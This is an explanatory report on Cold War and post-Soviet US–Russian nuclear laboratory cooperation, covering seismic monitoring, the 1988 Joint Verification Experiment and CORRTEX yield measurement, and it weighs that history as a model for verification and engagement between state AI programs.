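# US–Soviet and US–Russian laboratory cooperation as a model for engagement between state AI programs

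## What laboratory cooperation was and why it is raised for AI

In the late 1980s, scientists who designed nuclear weapons for the United States and the Soviet Union began to work together. They measured each other's test explosions and ran joint physics experiments. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, they also helped secure Russian plutonium and enriched uranium with locks, sensors and inventories. Participants called much of this work "lab-to-lab" cooperation, meaning that research institutes in the two countries arranged it directly with each other, with government permission but little day-to-day government direction. American laboratories ran a similar but shorter program with China in the 1990s. Most of the work with Russia had ended by 2015. People who write about artificial intelligence now cite lab-to-lab cooperation as a precedent for contact between American and Chinese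 AI developers.

### The weapons laboratories

A weapons laboratory is an institute that designs nuclear weapons. The United States has three: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Livermore in California, and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts. All three also do a good deal of open science. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that a delegation of Chinese scientists spent two days there in July 1978, mainly to learn about nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. The laboratory could receive them because it had kept some of its research outside the classified areas since the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Weapon designers therefore had subjects they could discuss with foreigners.

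The American government owns these laboratories and hires contractors to run them. During the Manhattan Project, it asked the University of California to operate Los Alamos. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen laboratories now work this way. The contractor can be a university or a company. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Western Electric ran Sandia until Lockheed Martin took over in 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary followed in 2017. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that it has been managed since October 2007 by a company whose members include the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel.

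When Hecker negotiated with Russian institutes in the 1990s, he was a university's employee in charge of government property. Sandia National Laboratories says this arrangement leaves scientists "largely insulated from political pressures" and free to give honest advice. Sandia is itself run by a contractor, so this is a self-assessment, and the insulation has limits. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons laboratories, keeps an office at each one to oversee all aspects of its operations, according to the National Academies.

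In the Soviet Union, a ministry ran the weapons institutes directly, without contractors. For most of the Cold War it was called the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. The two main institutes were VNIIEF, in the closed city of Sarov, and VNIITF, in the closed city of Snezhinsk. Neither city appeared on Soviet maps until after the Cold War, and Americans first knew them by their postal code names, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table in Los Alamos's own magazine, *Los Alamos Science*, American physicists described Arzamas-16 as the counterpart of Los Alamos and Chelyabinsk-70 as the counterpart of Livermore.

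The secrecy extended to where people worked. Max Fowler, a Los Alamos specialist in very strong magnetic fields, came across the work of the Soviet physicist Alexander Pavlovskii in 1965. Soviet authorities kept Pavlovskii away from international conferences in 1965 and 1979, and the two men met only in 1982. Fowler had assumed that Pavlovskii worked at a civilian reactor institute in Moscow, but learned in 1989 that he worked in the city where the Soviets built their first atomic bomb.

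After the Soviet collapse, President Boris Yeltsin turned the old ministry into the Ministry for Atomic Energy, or Minatom, which kept both civilian and weapons work. Its first minister, Viktor Mikhailov, had led the Soviet technical team at the Nevada test site in 1988. Mikhailov could approve cooperation in Moscow and had already taken part in it, while Hecker had to persuade officials in Washington who lacked that experience. China's weapons laboratory answers to the military, unlike those in either country. According to Hecker, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, reports to the armaments department of the People's Liberation Army.

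### Verification, confidence-building and the three tracks

All of the cases share two purposes. One is verification, the methods by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same idea to AI, where a verification mechanism gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In the nuclear case, the rule might limit a test's yield (the energy the explosion releases), and the mechanism might be an instrument that measures that energy.

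In confidence-building, rivals visit each other, exchange data or explain their procedures so that each has less reason to suspect the other. This requires less than verification because the rivals need not have signed any rule that could be checked. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes an AI version in which the United States and China would tell each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their internal systems have become. The exchange is partly meant to prepare for later verification.

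The two purposes are hard to separate in practice. The official purpose of the 1988 experiment was to compare methods of measuring yield. Mikhailov, who took part, later said its main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, in a remark preserved by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California.

Diplomats also sort contacts by who is in the room. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, gives the usual definitions:

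- **Track 1** is official diplomacy, in which governments talk to each other directly. Arms control negotiations belong here.
- **Track 1.5** brings officials together with outside experts in a less formal setting. A dialogue on nuclear strategy between China and the United States ran in this form from 2004 to 2019, with think-tank researchers, retired officials and serving officers at the same table.
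- **Track 2** involves outside experts only. Unofficial talks of this kind preceded the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

Laboratory cooperation fits badly into the scheme of diplomatic tracks. When the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories met in 1992, the Americans worked for a university and the Russians for a ministry. None were diplomats, but all held their country's most closely guarded secrets. Track 1.5 is probably the nearest label, but it refers to conversations, and the laboratories later built and tested things together.

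### Timeline, 1986 to 2026

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline* supplies most of the American and Russian dates up to 2015. It omits the private seismic agreement of 1986, which began contact at the test sites. PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation* and an account on the website Russia Matters give the order in which the programs shut in the closing years. AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, has published a short history of the Chinese program.

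| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agrees with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. |
| August and September 1988 | American and Soviet weapons scientists measure one nuclear test in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan: the Joint Verification Experiment. |
| 1990 | Soviet institute leaders invite Los Alamos and Livermore scientists to the closed cities. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which caps underground tests at 150 kilotons, enters into force in December. |
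| December 1991 | President George H. W. Bush signs the Nunn–Lugar Act, which funds the dismantling and safeguarding of Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union dissolves. |
| February 1992 | The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchange visits. |
| September 1993 | Los Alamos and VNIIEF scientists carry out their first joint experiment, at VNIIEF. |
| 1994 | Los Alamos signs the first contracts to help secure Russian nuclear material. The two governments sign an agreement on exchanges about warhead safety and security. |
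| 1994–1999 | American laboratories work with Chinese weapons scientists on nuclear material accounting and arms control verification. |
| June 2005 | The American–Russian warhead agreement expires. |
| June 2013 | Russia declines to renew the umbrella agreement, the accord that set the legal terms for Nunn–Lugar projects on its soil. |
| November and December 2014 | Some months after annexing Crimea, Russia refuses new nuclear security projects for 2015, and the agreement on protecting nuclear material ends. |
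| July 2026 | American and Chinese experts hold a Track 2 meeting on nuclear security outside Beijing. |

Official contact between the United States and China on nuclear security had broken down by then. NTI (2026), which co-hosted the July meeting, said the meeting was meant to keep experts talking.

### The question for AI

Two recent proposals apply the precedent to AI. A November 2025 commentary in China Daily pointed to Cold War laboratory cooperation on nuclear material security as a model for joint American and Chinese work on AI safety. The laboratories' work on material security began in 1994, after the Cold War, so it is weaker evidence about cooperation between active rivals than the commentary suggests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the American government has taken direct control of the effort to build artificial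 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. As part of that effort, she would set up a verification project at an Energy Department laboratory, possibly Sandia, and open it to foreign partners. She reasons that tools for checking an agreement are less sensitive than the AI models themselves, so the team could work outside the secret core of the project. She cites the 1988 experiment as evidence that adversaries can develop such tools together.

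No such government project exists at present. Private companies build the leading American models, and *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026) describes the United States as "not close to formal nationalization". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project* (Situational Awareness) that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He wanted it to beat China and then lead a nonproliferation regime, a very different aim from joint experiments. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers whether merging the Western efforts would be wise and finds it unclear whether that would speed up or slow down the race with China.

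Assuming governments build frontier AI through state programs, which they own or direct, the narrower question here is whether scientists in those programs would find it easier to open technical channels with a rival country than scientists at private firms do. The argument that they would is as follows.

1. **A state program has a clear counterpart.** Los Alamos could look across at Arzamas-16 and see an institute with the same job. A private firm is one of several in its country and cannot speak for the others, and its foreign competitors are in the same position.
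2. **A state has the legal authority to share.** The government that makes a fact secret can also release it, and it can sign the agreements on access and liability that foreign visits require. A firm has to ask.
3. **A state program has no shareholders and no exposure to antitrust law.** Firms that compete with each other run a legal risk when they coordinate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) finds that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI developers even from joint safety research, and cites a request from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for clearer rules. Managers of a state program answer to neither investors nor competition authorities.
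4. **Scientists in state programs share a professional identity.** They do similar work for similar employers and live under similar restrictions. "As scientists and engineers, we spoke the same language," Hecker said of the Russians in an interview with Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*.

If all four hold, scientists in a state program should face fewer obstacles to meeting with a rival's scientists. Games in which players act out an AI race offer some support for state control more generally. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), nationalization combined with international agreements handled the coordination problems best and gave players their best chance of winning.

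### Ownership, authorization and discretion

The nuclear cases combine three properties that the argument treats as one under the label "state program." Ownership means holding title to the laboratory and its results. Authorization is a government's permission for a particular kind of contact. Discretion is what the scientists can decide themselves, such as whom to approach, which subjects to propose and how to solve a technical problem when they meet.

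States owned the weapons laboratories on both sides throughout, so ownership cannot explain why cooperation went from impossible to routine within a few years. In June 1989 Pavlovskii wrote to Fowler that it was "high time to think about a joint program" of experiments on magnetic fields. Fowler also wanted to do the work and carried the letter home to Los Alamos, but the two men had no channel through which to begin. He told Los Alamos Science that "there was no way to respond."

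Washington then gave permission in stages. *National laboratory technical exchanges with institutions and laboratories* records that in March 1992 the Energy and State Departments issued guidelines to encourage and direct laboratory cooperation with the former Soviet republics. The guidelines favored projects outside weapons work and were meant to keep Soviet weapons scientists from emigrating to countries that might want a bomb. Hecker had returned from Russia with a longer list, which included safeguarding nuclear material, and he told Phippen that the main response in Washington was "No way." In 1994 Charles Curtis of the Energy Department approved closer work, starting with nuclear material. The two accounts are compatible if Washington approved the basic science early and held back on the rest, which also matches the order of events in the timeline.

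A government can also authorize a project and leave scientists to work out how to do it. The agreements of the early 1990s on moving and dismantling Soviet warheads were formal accords between states, but laboratory experts "hammered out their technical details", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*.

In 1980 a Chinese physicist invited Harold Agnew to visit China. Agnew had directed Los Alamos until he left to run General Atomics, a private company. He accepted on condition that he could see Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, and became the first Westerner to do so. He walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for American specialists who wanted to know what the ground was like. According to Hecker, Agnew said that he went as a private citizen with no government agency behind him. His hosts could hardly have opened a nuclear test site without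 official consent, but by his account the American side of the visit needed only an individual willing to go.

The same separation exists in AI. The Cairo Review argues that the American contest over AI companies is now more about authority than ownership. Its main example is the government's temporary restriction in 2026 on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which the company had judged ready for release. Anthropic remained private throughout. China's leading developers are largely private too, but the state can steer them through security reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to take them over.

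## Private seismologists at the Soviet test site, 1986–1988

In July 1986, university seismologists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organization founded by lawyers in 1970, set up a seismic station in the hills of eastern Kazakhstan, some 200 kilometers from the Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk. They were the first Americans to run instruments near the site. Weapons scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore did not reach the test site until 1988. NRDC did no seismology of its own and had no mandate from the US government, but it had a plan to settle a long dispute over whether the Soviet Union was cheating on a treaty.

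### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Nixon proposed 100 kilotons, and the Americans raised the number overnight because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. The figure had little to do with what seismologists could verify.

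The Senate did not consent to the treaty until 1990, although both governments said they were observing it from 1976. President Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted to ban testing completely. President Reagan opposed a complete ban and wanted better verification before ratifying even the 1974 limit.

The delay in ratification made the quarrel worse. On ratification, each side was to hand over data about its test sites, including the yields of two explosions in each geologically distinct area, which American analysts could have used to check their estimates. Without ratification, they had to wait until June 1988 for such data. In 1976 the Air Force center that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. The Reagan administration made the charge publicly,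 telling Congress several times that Soviet violations were "likely".

### From magnitude to yield

Seismometers thousands of kilometers away can record an underground explosion. Analysts first turn the recording into a magnitude. For the P wave, the compression wave that arrives first, they divide the amplitude by the period, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. They average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield with a formula:

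m = a + b log W

Here m is the magnitude, W is the yield in kilotons, the logarithm is to base 10, and a and b are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. American analysts had fitted their constants to tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the mantle under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under the Kazakh site transmits waves strongly. The same explosion therefore produces a P-wave magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Analysts have to subtract this bias before they use the Nevada formula.

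Suppose the Soviet Union set off a 100-kiloton explosion, well inside the limit. Washington classified the constants its analysts used, so this example uses round figures of a = 4 and b = 0.75, with a bias of 0.35. In Nevada the explosion would have a magnitude of 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.5. In Kazakhstan the bias raises it to 5.85. An analyst who puts 5.85 into the Nevada formula gets log W = (5.85 − 4) / 0.75 = 2.47, or a yield of about 293 kilotons.

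| Bias correction | Magnitude after correction | Estimated yield of the 100-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.85 | 293 kilotons |
| Half (0.175) | 5.675 | 171 kilotons |
| Full (0.35) | 5.5 | 100 kilotons |

The half correction is close to what American analysts did. In 1977 the Air Force center's scientific panel agreed on the need for a correction, but van der Vink and Paine say it recommended only about half of what the seismic data supported, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Such caution is understandable in an intelligence agency, but with the figures above it makes every Soviet test over about 88 kilotons look illegal. The government raised the correction several times over the next decade and kept making the accusation.

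Specialists had known since the 1960s that the Nevada formula could overestimate the yield of explosions at other sites. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, in a test called LONGSHOT, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Officials also pointed to random scatter. American estimates had an uncertainty of a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that scatter could just as easily make it look like 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error to hide a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment found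 that, depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates over the 150-kiloton limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests over it.

Analysts can reduce the scatter in their estimates by combining measurements of different kinds of seismic wave. Combining two independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and adding a third such method reduces it to 1.5. This does not remove bias, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. To determine the bias, seismologists needed measurements from Kazakhstan.

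### Permission and money

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to join him. Thomas Cochran, senior scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), thought scientists could try out the monitoring equipment for a test ban without waiting for a treaty. At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, he proposed monitoring stations around both countries' main test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, got his government's approval, and the two organizations signed an agreement on 28 May.

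In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) recalled that NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an American export license in just over a week. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments. The first station was running at Karkaralinsk six weeks after the signing, and two more followed at Bayanaul and Karasu by the end of August.

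American foundations, including MacArthur and Carnegie, provided most of the money on the American side, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987). The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the group's first-year costs at $2.4 million. The Soviet side built the permanent stations, with power lines, living quarters and boreholes up to 100 meters deep to keep the sensors away from surface noise.

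Soviet approval was harder to get than the six days suggest. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018), the Defense Ministry and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the weapons institutes, both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. Soviet censors were still cutting articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, even those that defended the Soviet Union. But Gorbachev wanted to show Washington that he was serious about arms control, and the project gave him a way to do it.

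Only the American side of the project was private. NRDC's partner, the Academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth, had a special section that did the scientific work for the Soviet military's monitoring of nuclear tests.

### What the stations recorded

Within two weeks the station at Karkaralinsk had clearly recorded a seismic event 626 kilometers away, with usable signal up to at least 30 cycles per second. High frequencies are useful for detecting secret tests because explosions produce relatively more of them than earthquakes do, and because muffling a test by setting it off in a large cavity reduces them much less than low frequencies.

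The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and did not let the Americans record the tests. A few days before each test, a military officer flew to each station to see the instruments shut down and sealed, and an official came back the day after the test to let the team restart them. Getting people to the remote stations took so long that in the first weeks the instruments were off about half the time. NRDC did get advance notice of Soviet tests, which the government had not previously announced.

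Cochran had a way around the shutdowns. A P wave loses as much strength going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does going the other way, so seismologists could record an American test at the Kazakh stations, calculate the loss from the test's yield, and apply the result to Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. This method required the yields of American tests, which only the American government knew.

Chemical explosions gave both teams a seismic source they could measure openly. In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three of them in Kazakhstan. According to Cochran (1989) in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*, the aims were to test the stations' sensitivity, see how well high-frequency waves traveled in the region, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes.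 Each charge was 10 or 20 tons, and the teams fired one of the three on the test site. Three American congressmen watched a 10-ton shot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

A station 255 kilometers away clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion, 15,000 times smaller than the treaty limit, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

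The return experiment took place in Nevada, where the teams had put stations at Nelson and Troy Canyon, with a third at Deep Springs, California. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada* announced explosions of up to 15 tons for 29 April 1988. Amramina and Pilipenko, however, report three explosions of 10 and 20 tons, as in Kazakhstan, and say the stations detected all of them. At Deep Springs, Soviet engineers recorded an explosion on a digital system they had brought from the Soviet Union and installed beside the American one.

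The two sets of measurements fit the explanation that American seismologists had given for the supposed violations. An explosion at Semipalatinsk should produce waves more than twice as large as those from an equally powerful explosion in Nevada, measured at the same distance. Doubling the amplitude adds 0.3 magnitude units, which is the lower end of the bias in the Office of Technology Assessment's report. The Soviet team could also locate explosions to within three to five kilometers. The Russian historians conclude that three stations 200 to 300 kilometers from a test site could detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons.

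Monitoring a whole country is much harder than monitoring one test site. In 1988 specialists still disagreed about how far results from around one site applied to the rest of the Soviet Union, where someone might hide a small test among mining blasts. Their estimates of the smallest yield that a good internal network could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons.

Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of what the project found. The case for Soviet compliance did not depend on the project either. In February 1987 the head of Livermore's treaty verification program told the Senate that the statistics of Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. That testimony was better evidence than anything NRDC could offer at the time, because Livermore's weapons work depended on testing. NRDC's contribution was to show publicly that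 American instruments could operate inside the Soviet Union, which few people in Washington had expected the Soviet government to allow.

### The American objections

The Reagan administration made the return visits difficult. When Soviet seismologists planned a trip in autumn 1986 to choose the American sites, it said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the on-site method of measuring yield that it wanted the Soviet Union to accept. Moscow refused, and the visitors got seven days in the country and chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples in La Jolla, California. The administration set the same terms for the next group in 1987, and the State Department relaxed them only in time for the 1988 explosions.

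Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticized the project. The Natural Resources Defense Council said others in the executive branch gave it "quiet encouragement". The quick export license also suggests that the government was divided.

The administration had a reasonable technical complaint. Robert Barker of the Defense Department told the Senate that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory and were extrapolating from tests elsewhere. But when members of Congress proposed in 1987 that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union, the White House rejected the proposal.

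Van der Vink and Paine think officials were using verification to delay a complete test ban. Neither is a neutral historian, since Paine worked for NRDC and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, described much the same strategy in print in 1988. Opponents of a ban also had reason to fear the project. In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC claimed some of the credit for the vote, though that claim is hard to check. The provision died in negotiations with the Senate.

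### Warheads on the Black Sea

In 1989 NRDC and the Academy moved on to warheads, testing several kinds of radiation detector near Yalta, on the Black Sea, to see whether inspectors could tell if a ship was carrying nuclear weapons. *Publications and Presentations* (Cochran 2026) lists a 1990 *Science* article on the gamma rays from a Soviet cruise-missile warhead. Gamma rays can reveal what a warhead is made of, a problem the weapons laboratories later tried to solve with information barriers.

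### What NRDC could do that a laboratory could not

In 1979 the American government proposed putting a seismic station in the Soviet Union, at Obninsk. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then their troops were in Afghanistan, and Washington withdrew the offer because of its new controls on exporting technology. By September 1988 a station was running at Obninsk under NRDC's agreement with the Academy.

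The US government only had to let NRDC go ahead, but it would have had to send experts from Los Alamos or Livermore itself, which would have looked like a change of policy. In February 1987 Velikhov invited experts from both laboratories to a Moscow workshop on methods of measuring yields, including CORRTEX, but none came. State ownership gave the laboratories better experts and secret data, but at this stage it also seems to have kept them from taking part.

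NRDC could also publish what it learned. The two governments exchanged the yields of five past tests each in 1988, but Cochran (1990) complained in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that Washington still kept the figures classified, although Moscow did not object to releasing them.

NRDC could not issue visas, commit either government to anything, or measure a nuclear explosion at the source, as the weapons laboratories did in 1988. Donors also could not be expected to support a network of stations indefinitely, and NRDC had wanted from early on to hand the project to the US government. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began to take over, with federal money. By then the stations had started to move from Semipalatinsk to sites across the Soviet Union. In 1990 the two governments agreed on how to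 verify the 1974 treaty and named three Soviet stations for measuring yields. Two of them, Arti and Obninsk, had begun under NRDC.

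## The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

On 17 August 1988, Soviet weapons scientists measured the yield of an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, using a cable that ran down a hole a few meters from the bomb. Four weeks later, American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. The two governments hoped this pair of tests, called the Joint Verification Experiment, would settle how each side could check the other's compliance with the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The American laboratories had stayed away from Velikhov's Moscow workshop on yield measurement eighteen months earlier, but their staff lived at the Soviet test site during the experiment.

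### From stalled talks to an agreement

Don Eilers and Don Westervelt of Los Alamos began work on CORRTEX in 1975, soon after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty, and first used it on an American test in 1976. Eilers told Los Alamos Science that his Soviet counterparts in the treaty talks of the 1970s came from Chelyabinsk-70, and that he met the same people again in Geneva in 1986. A few weapons scientists from the two countries had therefore met before the experiment, although the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls it their first opportunity to meet and work together. They had certainly not worked together before.

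In 1984 President Reagan proposed at the United Nations that each side use CORRTEX at the other's test site. The Soviet government preferred seismology, which did not require foreigners near the bomb. Experts from both countries, including Eilers on the American side, began meeting in Geneva in July 1986. They held two-week sessions for about a year and a half, and Eilers recalled that the delegations mostly looked at one another across the table. The state scientists had official permission to talk and years of experience with a common technical problem, but they made no progress until their ministers wanted a result.

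In September 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed full-scale negotiations. Formal delegations arrived in Geneva that November, with senior specialists from the weapons laboratories to help the diplomats. At the Washington summit in December, the two governments agreed to design and carry out the experiment. Nobody has established whose idea the experiment was. The White House called it an American initiative. Nikolai Voloshin of Chelyabinsk-70 wrote that the Soviet side had proposed it at a ministerial meeting in April 1987. Barker, who led the American delegation, remembered that it came up over a cup of tea in Washington. Hecker later heard in Russia that it had come from a committee of the two countries' academies of sciences.

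Each side then inspected the other's test site. In January 1988 Barker took twenty Americans to Semipalatinsk, where the nights were about thirty degrees below zero and armed guards surrounded the hotel. On the first night the Americans complained that guards had stopped them fifty yards short of the agreed walking distance, and Barker settled the matter with the site's commanding general. The Soviet delegation came to Nevada later that month. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the Soviet visitors touring a CORRTEX instrument trailer and standing in front of a drill bit ten feet across, at a time when Soviet crews could drill holes only three feet wide.

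Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the 105-page agreement in Moscow at the end of May. Soviet technicians had already been working in Nevada since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, so the governments had not waited for the signature to begin.

### How CORRTEX measures a yield

An underground nuclear explosion drives a shock wave into the surrounding rock, and a more powerful explosion produces a faster wave. CORRTEX tracks that wave in the first few thousandths of a second. Specialists call CORRTEX a hydrodynamic method because the pressure close to the bomb is so high that the rock behaves like a fluid.

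1. Before the test, a crew drills a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb, and lowers an electrical cable to a point below the bomb.
2. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return. The round trip gives the length of the cable.
3. When the bomb explodes, its electromagnetic pulse reaches the recorder and marks the start of the explosion.
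4. The shock wave crushes the cable and shorts it. Pulses now come back from the crushed point. As the shock wave spreads, this point moves up the hole and the round trip gets shorter.
5. Analysts work out how far the crushed point is above the bomb. They combine this height with the distance between the two holes, as in any right-angled triangle, to get the radius of the shock wave at each moment.

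The cable has to be strong enough to survive other disturbances and weak enough for the shock wave to crush it.

To turn radius and time into a yield, American analysts used an equation called the Los Alamos Formula. The Office of Technology Assessment published it in 1988 with one commonly used set of constants:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius of the shock wave in meters, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. Los Alamos fitted the formula to measurements of past explosions and did not derive it from theory. Collecting the powers of W gives a simpler form:

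R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475

The exponent on W is small, so yield has only a weak effect on radius. The shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion, the treaty limit, travels 6.29 × 150^0.175 = 15.1 meters in the first millisecond. The shock wave from a 300-kiloton explosion, twice the limit, travels 17.1 meters in the same time, only two meters farther.

To calculate the yield from the radius, analysts raise the radius to the power 1/0.175, or about 5.7, so a 1 percent error in the radius becomes an error of almost 6 percent in the yield. The table gives the yield they would calculate for a 150-kiloton explosion if they overestimated the radius.

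| Error in the radius | Calculated yield, reading taken at 1 millisecond | Calculated yield, reading taken at 2 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| 10 centimeters | 156 kilotons | 154 kilotons |
| 50 centimeters | 181 kilotons | 172 kilotons |
| 1 meter | 216 kilotons | 196 kilotons |

The Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb was that a one-meter error changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons near the limit. Such an error is easy to make because the bomb in Nevada lay 2,020 feet (a little over 600 meters) down, and a drill that strays by a tenth of a degree over that depth ends up a meter off course. Surveyors therefore checked the holes with laser or gyroscopic instruments. Taking more readings does not correct for a badly surveyed hole, because every reading contains the same error.

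The type of rock also matters. In the rocks that Americans knew from their own tests, mostly in Nevada, explosions of the same yield produce shock waves of nearly the same radius for a short period, whatever the rock. For a 150-kiloton explosion, this period lasts from about 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds after detonation, as the shock wave's radius grows from 11 to 24 meters. Outside that period, or in unfamiliar rock, the formula can be badly wrong. When analysts applied it to a small explosion in alluvium, the loose sediment of desert basins, it gave about 60 percent of the true yield.

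In 1988 the laboratories used a computer model of each explosion as well as the formula. For the model, they took rock from near the point of each explosion and measured how shock waves traveled through it. John Shaner, a shock-wave physicist at Los Alamos, worried that American and Soviet measurements might differ enough to give the two sides different yield estimates. In July the teams compared their first rock measurements in Nevada and found that the results agreed closely.

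### Work at the two test sites

Forty-five Soviet personnel were working in Nevada by August. They lived in Mercury, a government settlement, and commuted 35 miles to the drilling site. The United States carried out six other nuclear tests while they were there, and the Soviet personnel had to stay in Mercury during those tests.

The American team at Semipalatinsk wanted a hole drilled to its own standards, so the Soviet hosts invited it to bring its own rig. American C-5 military transport planes flew across the Soviet Union and landed at the test site. C. Paul Robinson, who led the American delegation in Geneva and had earlier run the weapons program at Los Alamos, said he still could not believe it.

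An Energy Department official put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million. An ordinary American nuclear test cost between $10 million and $60 million, so a jointly measured test cost no more than the laboratories' usual work. But it was far beyond private means. The NRDC project's first-year budget was about a tenth of that $25 million.

On 28 June, each government gave the other the yields of five past tests, along with seismic, geological and geographic data and rock cores from its test areas. The Energy Department's Troy Wade said Americans had never before seen Soviet yields or geological data. Each government could use the data to check seismic estimates only if it trusted the yields it received.

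### Keeping the bomb's design secret

Los Alamos had designed CORRTEX to reveal only a bomb's yield, but the Office of Technology Assessment identified three ways a foreign monitoring team could learn more. The team would spend about ten weeks at the test site and watch the preparations. It would also have to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb. And its cables would pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, from which a specialist could work out details of the design and how well the bomb had performed.

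The canister was the hardest of these to deal with, because the accuracy of the yield measurement depended on it. Van der Vink and Paine report that if the bomb sits at one end of a long canister, energy flows toward the other end and can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. A host could exploit this to disguise a large test. To prevent this, inspectors needed limits on the canister's size that they could verify, which meant looking closely at the equipment the host most wanted to hide. The accuracy of seismic measurements made hundreds of kilometers away did not depend on seeing that equipment.

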